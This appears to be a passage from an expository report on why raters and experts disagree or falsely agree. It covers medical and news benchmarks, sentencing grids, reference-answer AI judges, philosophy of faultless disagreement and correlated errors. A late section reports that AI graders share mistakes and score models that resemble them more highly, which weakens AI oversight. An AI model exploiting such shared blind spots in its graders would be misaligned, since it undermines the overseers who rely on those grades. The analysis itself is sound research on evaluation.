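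This result may apply only to one kind of criterion. Physicians disagreed on 19.2% of the cases in the table, the same rate as in the part of HealthBench about hedging. The cases probably come from that part, so they may mainly test whether a response conveys the right degree of uncertainty. Physicians might disagree more if they had to choose a treatment. The data also allow for a modest effect of medical uncertainty, with a disagreement rate of up to about 16% instead of 13.4%.

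The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so it predicts individual disputes poorly, but its practical effect could be larger than this suggests. If the disagreement rate for cases with missing information fell from 28.0% to 13.2%, about 500 of the roughly 1,640 disputes in the table would disappear, or about 31%. Missing information could cause many disputes and still predict them poorly, because 72% of the cases with missing information had no dispute.

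That calculation assumes that the missing information caused the extra disputes, which the study can't establish because nobody supplied the information and asked the physicians to grade the cases again. The criteria may also differ between the groups, and the analysis doesn't appear to hold them constant. The choice of criterion explains 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, so harder criteria could account for much of the gap. A separate comparison of 3,230 cases also found more disagreement where the question lacked enough context (35.3%) than where it had enough (25.8%).

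Other explanations had less support. Physicians didn't disagree detectably less on questions in their own specialty, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer specialties from the cases each physician graded. The researchers also tried to predict disputes from features such as the length of the response and the wording of the criterion. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, their model would identify the disputed one about 58% of the time. A model that used numerical representations of the full text did no better than guessing.

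The dataset has only two graders for most cases, so an analysis can't distinguish a single careless verdict from an even split in the profession. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can measure how much of the disagreement is occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it might be 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance, but they extrapolate this from the pathologists who reread biopsies.

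### How strict is the standard?

Raters can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether it is good enough. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked experts in fields such as journalism and foreign policy to assess AI models' answers to questions about political news. The experts followed written standards, and their agreement varied with the question.

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha |
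|---|---|
| What type of source does the answer cite? | 0.83 |
| Is the answer politically neutral? | 0.72 |
| Is the source a state-controlled news outlet? | 0.69 |
| Does the answer lean left, right or neither way? | 0.65 |
| Does the evidence support this factual claim? | 0.39 |

Raters agreed least about whether factual claims were true, although that question sounds easiest to check. Their instructions were to answer "false" only if there was clear evidence against a claim, and "true" otherwise, even if the claim was ambiguous, but they still had to decide what counted as clear. For neutrality, senior experts had written a flowchart with rules for each type of question, and the raters applied them consistently. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could dispute those rules, so the high alpha shows that the rules are reproducible but not that they define neutrality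 correctly.

Wilde and colleagues read the experts' reasons and concluded that most of their disagreements about claims came from how strictly they applied the standard. For example, one claim was that most countries openly regard the UN Security Council as seriously lacking in legitimacy. Two experts could find the same government statements and disagree about whether those statements justified the word "most". Wilde and colleagues don't say how many disagreements were of this kind, so it is unclear how large a majority they mean.

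The low alpha partly reflects an uneven mix of answers, because the researchers selected the claims so that about 20% were unsupported. If the experts also rejected about 20% of them, an alpha of 0.39 would mean they agreed on about 80% of the claims.

If two raters differ only in strictness, their disagreements should all go the same way. Suppose a strict expert rejects 30 of 100 claims and a lenient one rejects 12. If only strictness separates them, the 30 will include all 12, and the strict expert will be the one rejecting the claim in all 18 disagreements. Slips would produce some disagreements in each direction. Researchers could run this check on existing ratings, provided that the same pair had rated enough items.

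Strictness was probably only part of the problem. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false but the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or had found a real ambiguity with an identifiable problem. One answer, for example, stated that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. An expert might have accepted this as close enough or missed the word "all".

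### Disagreement as information

Keeping only the majority answer treats every minority answer as a mistake. Aroyo and Welty (2015) challenged the assumption that each item has a single true label. Borgohain and Mariathas recount that Aroyo and Welty traced disagreement to ambiguous content and incomplete guidelines as well as to differences between annotators. Plank (2022) and others describe human label variation as a property of many annotation tasks rather than just noise. One proposal is to keep the full range of answers, so that a developer can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of experts.

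Kraus and Kroll object to the most extreme version of this view, that every answer should be kept because no answer to a subjective question is more valid than another. Even on subjective questions, people misread instructions and get tired. They recommend removing as much of this noise as possible with clear instructions, practice rounds and short tasks before treating the remaining disagreement as meaningful. They also warn against defining vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules can stop raters from using their ordinary understanding.

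Some slips will remain however carefully a team prepares, but repeated items can help to correct for them. Suppose 30% of raters prefer response B to response A. If a share $s$ of people really prefer B and everyone clicks the wrong button with probability $\epsilon$, the observed share is

$$s(1-\epsilon) + (1-s)\epsilon$$

If 30% of raters choose B, it could be that 30% prefer B and nobody slips, or that nobody prefers B and everyone slips 30% of the time. Showing people the same pair twice helps tell these apart. If people slip with probability $\epsilon$, they contradict themselves at a rate of $2\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$. If that rate is 18%, then $\epsilon$ is 10% and the share who prefer B, $s$, is 25%. Most of the votes for B then reflect a real preference, which a majority vote would have discarded.

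## Does a more precise question become more checkable?

Raters often agree more when a question becomes more precise. This may be because the new version captures what the original question meant, or because it is a different, easier question. The original question has become more checkable only in the first case.

### Adding context or adding rules

Raters may each be unsure what score to give, or they may each be sure but choose different scores. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, call the first problem ambiguity and the second disagreement. They tried to reduce ambiguity by supplying more information about the item, and disagreement by adding rules to the instructions. Nobody supplied more information for the HealthBench cases that lacked it.

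Instead of giving a single score, each rater marked the lowest and highest scores they would accept. On a scale from 0 to 1, an item's ambiguity $M_a$ and disagreement $M_d$ are

$$M_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (u_i-l_i), \qquad M_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\left(\frac{o_{ij}}{u_i-l_i}-(u_j-l_j)\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of raters, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of rater $i$'s range, and $o_{ij}$ is the length of the part it shares with rater $j$'s range. Subtracting $u_j-l_j$ allows for the fact that wide ranges overlap more by chance.

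Suppose one rater accepts scores from 0.2 to 0.4 and another accepts scores from 0.3 to 0.7. The average width, $M_a$, is 0.3. The shared part covers 0.5 of the first range and 0.25 of the second, compared with the 0.4 and 0.2 expected by chance. The raters agree slightly more than expected by chance, so $M_d$ is −0.075.

Crowdworkers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the items. A second group also saw an example sentence for each word, or the earlier comment being answered, as context. A third group saw extra rules that other crowdworkers had written after discussing items they disagreed about. The third group had not taken part in those discussions, so the experiment tested whether the written rules worked on their own.

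| Remedy and effect | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Context: ambiguity of the 5 most ambiguous items | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Rules: disagreement on the 5 most disputed items | −22.2% | −11.2% |
| Context: disagreement on all 50 items | +2.06% | +3.54% |

Chance probably exaggerates the improvements in the first two rows. Only five people in each group rated each item, so some of the highest scores were partly luck, and new raters would probably have given those items lower scores without any remedy. But chance would have lowered scores just as much under the wrong remedy, and neither remedy significantly reduced the problem it wasn't meant for.

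Over all 50 items, context reduced ambiguity in both tasks, and the small increases in disagreement were not statistically significant by Chen and Zhang's standard. The rules had no detectable effect on ambiguity or disagreement. Some were too narrow to help with many items, such as the rule that antonyms like "light" and "dark" are similar. Others were vague, such as the rule that condescending comments are likely to be toxic, which left raters to decide which comments were condescending. On the most disputed word pairs, the rules reduced disagreement but made individual raters less sure, perhaps because raters thought of more ways words can be similar.

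Chen and Zhang also simulated a project that applies each remedy only to the items that seem to need it most. Average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly. The simulation is biased towards this approach because it replaces scores that were high by luck with new ones and keeps scores that were low by luck.

### Can other experts apply the standard?

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough attempt to write rules. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, interviewed senior experts about how they judge AI answers to questions about the news. A small group at the company turned the experts' reasoning into written standards, and the company revises a standard when experts who apply it disagree too often.

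Two experts who had not helped write the standards then applied them to about 150 sources cited by AI models. *NewsBench* also reports their alphas, which were 0.83 for the type of source (six categories, such as scholarly and journalistic) and 0.69 for state control. The second figure is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.83, because few sources were state-controlled.

This shows that an outsider can read the standards and reach much the same labels without sharing an unwritten understanding with the people who wrote them. Anyone who doubts a label can also compare it with the rule. But no comparison group of experts judged the same sources without the standards, so we can't tell how much of the agreement the standards produced. Two experts might recognise a scholarly journal equally well without any instructions.

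Goldfarb and colleagues compared AI judges with and without the standards. A judge based on Claude that used the standards agreed with the experts about which sources were poor, with a kappa of 0.79. When Claude had to write its own scoring rules, the kappa was 0.03. However, the experts had themselves used the standards to label the sources, so the comparison mainly shows that a judge agrees more with the experts when it has the standards they used.

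As with the neutrality flowchart, high agreement doesn't show that the standards are right. Under these standards, RT and Xinhua count as state-controlled but the BBC, which receives public funding but has editorial independence, does not. Another panel might have decided that any state-funded outlet counts as state-controlled. Experts could have applied that rule at least as consistently, because funding is easier to look up than independence. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that a different panel might have produced different labels.

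### Sentencing by a grid

The United States has tested a precise standard on a much larger scale. Federal judges once had wide freedom to choose a sentence, and experiments found that they used it very differently. For crimes committed after 1 November 1987, they had to use a grid of 258 boxes. The rows represent the seriousness of the crime, the columns represent the offender's criminal record, and each box contains a narrow range of sentences. A range that starts at 80 months, for example, ends at about 100. Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances, such as an unusual case.

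*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges within 26 court offices that appeared to assign cases at random. In 1986–87, the average sentences of two judges in the same office typically differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because sentences had become longer.

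The guidelines were probably not the only cause. Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and judges did not use the guidelines in about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989. But a mandatory minimum is also a precise rule, so either explanation suggests that rules brought judges closer together. The study compares averages, so it can't show how far judges would have agreed on individual cases. It also measures sentences rather than time served. Before the guidelines, parole authorities used their own grid to decide when to release prisoners, so time served may have varied less than sentences did.

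Once judges had less freedom, other people's decisions mattered more. The sentence for a drug crime depends heavily on the quantity, and an undercover agent often decides how much to buy. Two judges may then give the same sentence because the agent has already set the quantity.

The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and in 2007 it gave judges more freedom to depart from them. According to *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013), a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before 2005 and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. The published version (Yang, 2014) uses data on almost 400,000 defendants and also reports that differences between judges doubled.

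We can put these figures on roughly the same scale as the earlier ones. If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, two judges chosen at random differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average. On that assumption, the typical gap grew from about 2.9 months to about 6.0, compared with 4.9 before the guidelines. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different courts. Also, Anderson and colleagues counted acquittals as sentences of zero, while Yang's data include only people who were sentenced.

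After 2005, judges still had a recommended range for each case, as precise as before. If they had been following the grid because they thought its sentences were right, making it optional should have changed little. Much of the earlier agreement therefore seems to have come from the obligation to follow it. Some of the agreement lasted, since Yang found that judges who had worked under the mandatory guidelines stayed closer to them than newly appointed judges did. Prosecutors may also have contributed to the gap between judges, because they seem to have considered who the judge was when deciding whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum.

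It is harder to tell whether the guidelines made sentences fairer. In 1991 the Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, reported that similar offenders were receiving more similar sentences. But it had used the guidelines' own factors to decide which offenders were similar. As Anderson and colleagues point out, its finding only showed that judges were following the guidelines. If a just sentence depends on something the guidelines leave out, every judge could give the same wrong sentence.

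Yang cites a 2010 survey in which 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, while 3% preferred the mandatory one. This is weak evidence that sentences had improved, since judges have an interest in keeping the discretion the advisory system gives them.

### Matching an expert's answer

AI developers can make a question more precise by giving the judge a reference answer to compare the response with. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward when a check finds its answer correct. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can do the checking. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to subjects such as medicine, law and psychology. They gave an AI judge a question, the end of a model's response and a reference answer,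 and asked whether the response matched the reference.

Su and colleagues' reference answers included expert-written answers to 638,000 college exam questions. Fewer than half of these were single numbers or expressions that a simple program could match, so they needed a judge that could recognise the same answer in different words. Two AI judges, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, largely agreed on which responses matched the reference answers, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88 for the exam questions and above 0.86 for a separate set of school mathematics questions. These figures don't measure how often people would agree with either model.

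The judges had an easier task than the experts who wrote the references, because the experts had already made the difficult judgment. A model that can't determine which drug a patient needs may still recognize that a response and a reference name the same drug. If the expert chose the wrong drug, the two judges would agree with each other while rejecting every correct response, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn the expert's mistake.

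Changing the form of a question can also make a correct reference answer misleading. The exam questions were originally multiple choice, and Su and colleagues removed the wrong options. Suppose a question asked which of four cities is in France, and the right option was Lyon. Without the options, "Paris" is also correct, but it doesn't match the reference.

A reference answer works best when there is only one right answer. An expert could write a model essay, but another good essay might argue the opposite. Two judges could agree that the essays don't match without learning which is better.

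### Good essays and five paragraphs

Suppose a school's teachers often disagree about whether an essay is good, so the school asks them to decide instead whether it has five paragraphs. The teachers now agree almost perfectly, and anyone can check their answers by counting, but the school no longer learns which essays are good. The UCLA scheme for classifying television violence had a similar problem.

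To illustrate the loss with numbers, take the majority verdict of a very large panel of teachers as the answer to the original question. Suppose each teacher matches that verdict on 80% of essays and makes mistakes independently, so that two teachers agree on 68%. Suppose also that half the essays are good, and that 60% of the good ones and 50% of the others have five paragraphs. If the school counts an essay as good only when it has five paragraphs, and counts every such essay as good, it will match the panel on only 55% of essays.

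A better replacement might be "Does the essay make a claim and support it with evidence?" Let $v$ be the share of essays on which the right answer to the new question matches the panel's verdict on the old one, and let $p$ be the probability that a teacher answers the new question correctly. If $p$ is the same whether or not the two questions have the same answer, the teacher matches the panel's verdict on a share

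$$vp+(1-v)(1-p)$$

With $v=0.95$ and $p=0.90$, this is 86%.

| Question | Two teachers agree | One teacher matches the panel | Majority of three matches | Majority of nine matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the essay good? | 68% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Does it have five paragraphs? | 100% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Does it support a claim with evidence? | 82% | 86% | 92% | 95% |

The question about evidence does better than the original with one or three teachers, but worse with nine. Adding teachers cancels out independent mistakes, but it can't correct a mismatch between the two questions. A precise substitute is therefore most useful when a project can get only a few raters per item.

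### Has the question changed?

A more precise question can also recover what the asker meant. People often leave out details they assume everyone knows, and Chen and Zhang's two kinds of context show why it matters which details someone puts back. A moderator who asks whether a comment is toxic presumably wants to know whether it was toxic in that conversation, so showing raters the earlier comment helps restore the intended question.

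For the word pairs, Chen and Zhang chose one of each word's meanings at random and illustrated it with a sentence. One rating screen example pairs "tiger" and "feline" with the sentence "He's a tiger on the tennis court." Someone who asks how similar these words are probably has the animal in mind. Yet context reduced the ambiguity of the most ambiguous items by similar amounts in both tasks, so we can't tell from this reduction whether the context recovered the intended question or changed it.

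Researchers could test this by asking a large group of new raters to answer the original question carefully, without seeing the new rules. If the rules capture what the question meant, their results should usually match the majority verdict. The people who first asked the question could then review the items where the rules and the majority differ. If a head teacher reads a brilliant essay with four paragraphs and still calls it good, the rule tests for something other than what she meant by "good". A moderator might instead see the earlier comment and say she had misjudged the reply, in which case the added context probably brings the question closer to what she meant.

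Two panels could also independently write standards for the same question, and new raters could apply both to the same items. If raters agreed 95% of the time when they used the same standard but only 70% when they used different ones, much of their agreement would come from the particular rules they received. Goldfarb and colleagues call it a priority to test whether labels stay the same across different groups of experts.

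Another test is to reward people for meeting the new standard and see whether their work improves by the old one. Students who know that teachers count paragraphs can add line breaks, and a panel judging the essays as a whole would see no improvement. If students know instead that teachers look for evidence, they may write better essays, or they may add quotations that have little to do with their argument.

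## Can experts disagree where an answer exists, or agree on a wrong one?

Experts often disagree about questions that have answers, and they sometimes agree on wrong ones. Disagreement is therefore weak evidence that a question has no answer. Agreement is good evidence for an answer only if the experts would probably not have agreed on it if it were wrong.

### Forecasts and conjectures

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon disagreed about whether a growing population would make raw materials scarcer. They bet on whether the prices of five metals, adjusted for inflation, would rise by 1990. Nobody knew who would win, but both men had agreed on how to settle the bet. The prices fell, and Ehrlich paid. The result didn't settle their larger dispute, because metal prices depend on much besides population, and Ehrlich would have won the same bet in many other decades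 of the twentieth century.

A forecast stated as a probability is harder to check. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), imagines that Rob thinks Brazil will probably win the World Cup and Mark thinks this is not probable. On one view of probability, both can be entirely reasonable even after sharing all their evidence, because they started from different assumptions. Even if Brazil wins, that wouldn't prove Rob right, since a team with a 20% chance wins one time in five. Many forecasts together are more informative. If Rob gives 70% to each of 100 unrelated events, Mark gives 40%, and 68 of the events happen, Rob's probabilities were clearly better.

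In mathematics, a single line can end a dispute. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that nobody could write a fifth power as the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 a computer search found that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Anyone with a calculator can confirm the counterexample. Mathematicians polled in 1965 might have all agreed or split evenly, but the counterexample would have been just as easy to check either way.

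Experts can also agree on a claim without being able to check its proof. Few mathematicians doubted Kepler's conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. But when Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, it relied on so much computer calculation that the referees, after years of work, would say only that they were 99% certain of it. In 2014, Hales and his collaborators finished a version that proof assistants could check.

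Experts can even disagree about whether a proof works. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki released what he described as a proof of the abc conjecture, a claim about whole numbers. Six years later Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a serious gap in it, and Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. Proof-checking software could not settle the dispute, because nobody had written out Mochizuki's argument in a formal language.

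Some mathematical questions may have no answer. Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, mentions the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it, and some philosophers think it is neither true nor false. Two mathematicians who disagreed about it might sound like two who disagreed about Euler's conjecture in 1965.

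### Must somebody be at fault?

The philosopher Crispin Wright proposed a way to tell questions that have a correct answer from those that don't in his 1992 book *Truth and Objectivity*. If two people count how often a name occurs in a document and get different totals, we know before looking at the document that at least one of them miscounted. If they disagree about whether snails are delicious, we can't be sure that either of them is wrong.

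Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple*, says an area of discussion has cognitive command if we can know in advance that any disagreement in it that doesn't come from vagueness involves a cognitive shortcoming, such as faulty reasoning, a misperception or missing information. Wright treats cognitive command as necessary for statements to represent the world in more than a minimal sense.

Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, contrasts "snails are delicious" with the claim that the snails eaten in France are not found in Scotland. People might argue about the second claim for years because the evidence is hard to collect, but they should never agree to differ and assume that nobody has made a mistake. They might eventually be right to do that about the taste of snails, although a dispute about taste can also result from ignorance, as when one person has never eaten a snail.

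Timothy Williamson objected that every area passes this test. Suppose one person thinks rhubarb is disgusting and another thinks it is delicious. It can't be both, so the opinions are not both true, and holding an untrue opinion looks like a shortcoming. Wright replied that this doesn't show which opinion is untrue, or even that one of them definitely is. To get from "not both are true" to "one of them is definitely untrue", Williamson has to assume there is a fact about rhubarb, which is the point in dispute.

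Wright supports his reply with the example of a colour on the border between red and purple. One competent speaker may call it purple, and another may decline to. An argument like Williamson's would prove that one of them has made an error, but most people would say that either description is allowed. Wright concludes that something must be wrong with the argument.

### Faultless disagreement

Kölbel calls a disagreement faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the matter, and it seems that neither would improve her view by changing it.

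A short proof seems to rule out disagreements in which neither side is mistaken. If Olivia thinks Matisse is the better painter and Felicity thinks he isn't, one of them believes something untrue, because either he is better or he isn't. Believing something untrue is a mistake. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to painting, so if it works, no disagreement is faultless.

Philosophers have tried several ways around the proof, and each has a cost.

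- Olivia and Felicity may not really disagree. If "Matisse is better" means "I prefer Matisse", both can be right. But then Felicity would not be contradicting Olivia when she replies "No, he isn't", and it sounds as though she is.
- One of them may be wrong without having done anything wrong. Each followed the right method, and one was unlucky. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it implies that the facts about painting can conflict with the verdict of someone who is fully informed and reasons perfectly.
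- Wright's later work denies that neither is mistaken but also declines to conclude that one of them is, because it rejects a step of classical logic. Kölbel objects that this leaves Wright unable to say that Olivia and Felicity are blameless in any sense.
- Kölbel's own solution is relativism, on which a claim about taste can be true from Olivia's perspective and untrue from Felicity's. A person makes a mistake only by believing something that is untrue from her own perspective.

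None of these has won general acceptance. Price notes that Wright revised his position in 2013 to allow faultless disagreement in some areas. In a 2021 paper, however, Wright reports that most theorists have come to reject the idea as incoherent.

Agreement rates can't settle the question, because they measure only how often people disagree, and cognitive command concerns what a disagreement must involve. Even if researchers investigated 100 disputes about essays and found a misreading behind every one, the next dispute might still be between two careful readers. Finding no fault in a dispute isn't conclusive either, because the disputed question may have an answer that nobody can work out. A failed search for faults suggests that an area may lack answers only if the search would probably have found any fault that existed. Earlier sections described tests that make such a search more thorough.

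### Do hard legal cases have right answers?

Philosophers of law have had a similar argument about judges. In H. L. A. Hart's best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a bicycle or a child's toy car. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general rules always leave such gaps, and that a judge who decides a case in a gap is making new law. If he is right, two judges could decide such a case differently without either misstating the law.

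Ronald Dworkin replied that the law contains principles as well as rules. He often discussed an 1889 New York case in which a young man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. The statute on wills, read literally, entitled him to it. The court rejected his claim, over a dissent, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that hard cases nearly always have a right answer, which follows from whatever principles best fit and justify the law as a whole. On this view, judges who disagree are looking for the same answer, and some of them are wrong about what it is.

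Both philosophers expected good judges to disagree in hard cases, so a five-to-four split fits either view. If the split disappeared once every judge had read an overlooked precedent, that would show that this particular case had an answer, which Hart could accept. A split that remained would fit both views. Wright's test doesn't settle the question either, because it excludes vague questions, and whether a bicycle is a vehicle is one of them.

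For anyone who wants to check a legal decision, the two views differ less than they seem to. Dworkin did not claim that lawyers could prove the right answer to everyone's satisfaction. If he is correct, a question can have a right answer without being checkable, since a hard case has one and the only way to look for it is to ask for another legal opinion.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

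Experts can also agree because the same misleading cue fools them. Suppose two moderators judge whether each of 100 comments is abusive, and both label any comment that contains a swear word as abusive. If 20 of the comments contain swear words but aren't abusive, and the moderators judge the other 80 correctly, they agree on all 100 comments but are only 80% accurate.

More realistically, they would also make some independent mistakes. If a share $s$ of the items fools both raters and each is right with probability $q$ on the rest, then

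$$\text{agreement} = s + (1-s)\left(q^2 + (1-q)^2\right), \qquad \text{accuracy} = (1-s)\,q$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $q = 0.9$, the raters agree on 85.6% of items and each is right on 72%. The earlier formula, which assumes independent errors, would give an accuracy of 92% for the same agreement rate. The next table lists other combinations of $s$ and $q$ that produce 85.6% agreement, and the highest accuracy a majority vote could reach with any number of raters if the same cue fools them all.

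| Items that fool everyone | One rater's accuracy | Limit for a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 20% | 72% | 80% |
| 30% | 62% | 70% |

The limit in the last column is an exception to Condorcet's jury theorem. Under the theorem, if people are each more likely to be right than wrong and judge independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Lundberg (2017) points out that shared information, culture or ideology weakens the case for independence. The theorem still holds with some dependence, provided the average correlation between people's judgments falls towards zero as the group grows. That might happen if each new member shares a background with only a few others, but a cue that misleads everyone keeps the correlation up however large the group becomes.

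### Why experts' judgments correlate

Experts can agree closely without copying each other or using the same information. Stephen Broomell and David Budescu modeled this mathematically in 2009, with each judge combining several cues into one judgment. The correlation between two judges depends partly on the number of cues, how much weight each judge gives them, and how consistently the judges apply those weights. Broomell and Budescu found that correlation between the cues was especially important.

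Suppose two auditors estimate how many errors there are in various companies' accounts. One uses the number of employees and the other uses the number of transactions, and these cues correlate at 0.8. If each auditor's estimates correlate at 0.95 with the chosen cue, and the rest is unrelated random error, the auditors' estimates correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.72. But if each cue correlates at only 0.4 with the true number of errors, each auditor's estimates correlate with the truth at only 0.95 × 0.4, or 0.38. The auditors agree well because large companies have many employees and many transactions, but a company's size is a poor guide to how well it keeps its books.

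Auditing researchers often can't find out whether an auditor's judgment was right, so they measure consensus instead. A. H. Ashton reported in 1985 that people who agreed more with others also tended to be more accurate. Consensus is a riskier substitute for accuracy when accuracy is poor. In *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, Davis, Kennedy and Maines (2000) therefore studied auditors who estimated how often errors occur, a task on which their accuracy is low to moderate. They asked whether experience affects the relation between consensus and accuracy.

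A simple model shows why poor accuracy matters. Suppose all the auditors' estimates contain one common component, and the rest of each auditor's estimate is independent error. Let $\lambda_i$ be the correlation of auditor $i$'s estimates with the common component, and let $r$ be the common component's correlation with the truth. Then

$$\text{corr}(i,j) = \lambda_i\lambda_j, \qquad \text{corr}(i,\text{truth}) = \lambda_i r$$

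Take one auditor with $\lambda = 0.9$, another with $\lambda = 0.5$, and a typical colleague with $\lambda = 0.7$.

| | Auditor with λ = 0.9 | Auditor with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the typical colleague | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with the truth if r = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Correlation with the truth if r = 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Correlation with the truth if r = −0.2 | −0.18 | −0.10 |

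When $r$ is high, a researcher can find the best auditors by looking for those who agree most with the others. When $r$ is 0.2, this method still picks the better auditors, but even they aren't very good. When $r$ is negative, because the whole profession relies on a cue that points the wrong way, the method picks the worse auditors. The agreement figures are the same in all three cases.

### Examiners who know the case history

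Forensic examiners may share information as well as training, because police or prosecutors can give them all the same account of a case. W. R. Oliver studied this in 2017 by asking forensic pathologists to interpret photographs of patterned skin injuries. According to slides from NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers, the pathologists' agreement and confidence were low without the case history and rose when they had it.

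Whether the pathologists' accuracy also rose depends on whether the history was true and relevant. A true report that somebody had hit the victim with a belt might have helped them recognise the mark of a buckle, but if a witness had invented the belt, the same report could have led them all to the same false conclusion. Their agreement would have risen in both cases. Even a true history causes a problem in court, because a jury might count a pathologist's opinion as independent support for the witness when it was partly based on the witness's account.

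The slides also summarise a 2016 study in which irrelevant information that pointed away from the correct judgment nearly doubled examiners' error rates. The slides come from a defence lawyers' association, which has an interest in such findings. In the review *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley accepts that irrelevant context can bias examiners but cautions that flawed methods and unrealistic conditions limit how much these studies can prove.

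Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving different examiners different histories for the same photograph. If examiners who read about a belt see a belt mark and those who read about a fall see a graze, the agreement within each group comes from the history. If nearly all of them see a belt mark whichever history they read, the agreement comes from the photograph.

### AI graders that err together

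Developers sometimes use several AI models as graders and treat their agreement as confirmation that a grade is right. The models may have learned from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

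Part of this overlap may come from faulty answer keys rather than real errors. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and the test will record a shared mistake. That would affect the most accurate models most, because faulty questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model grades another. Suppose a grader works out its own answer to each four-option question and accepts any response that matches. If the grader is wrong on 20% of questions, and its errors are independent of the other model's, it will accept about 7% of that model's wrong answers. But if the grader is also wrong on half of the questions the model gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will accept 30% of the model's wrong answers.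 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Both papers tested models from early 2025 or before, so the size of these effects may have changed.

Adding more graders helps less than it seems to. If $k$ graders have equally large errors that correlate at $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

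$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. With a correlation of 0.5, nine graders are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. A person who checks even a small random sample of the graders' unanimous verdicts against a reliable source would learn something that a tenth grader could not provide.

### When does consensus indicate knowledge?

Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based* (2013) that an outsider who can't assess a claim may believe it because the experts agree, but only if the outsider can rule out explanations for the agreement other than knowledge. The experts may have been right by luck. A shared bias or misleading evidence may have led them into an error they are unlikely to notice, which Miller calls epistemic misfortune. Or they may have had practical reasons to present a united front.

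Miller describes how leading American geneticists issued a joint report in 1956 on the effects of atomic radiation that concealed their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject and that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. A reader who took the report's unanimity as evidence would have overestimated how much the geneticists knew.

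According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions hold.

1. **Social calibration.** The experts share standards of evidence, formal methods and basic assumptions about what they are studying. Otherwise they may agree on words alone. Miller cites a United Nations conference on population in 1994, whose final document left terms such as "women's empowerment" open to different readings.
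2. **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion.
3. **Social diversity.** The people who agree come from varied backgrounds, so that one shared interest or prejudice is less likely to explain their agreement.

All three are matters of degree, and even together they make knowledge likely rather than certain. The first doesn't require experts to agree about everything. Physicists interpret quantum mechanics very differently but use the same mathematics. Miller would say their consensus covers what the mathematics predicts but not what it means.

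The third condition guards against shared bias, but it can fail too. Miller discusses the philosopher Miriam Solomon's argument that a varied group can reach an unjustified consensus by accident, if each subgroup favors the same theory for a different bad reason. One group of scientists might like a theory because it is simple and another because it suits their politics.

Raters can agree at a high rate without meeting all of these conditions. Two annotators who follow the same detailed guidelines are well calibrated, but they may rely on a single kind of evidence and have the same background. An alert person reading a scan and a program measuring it could both be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

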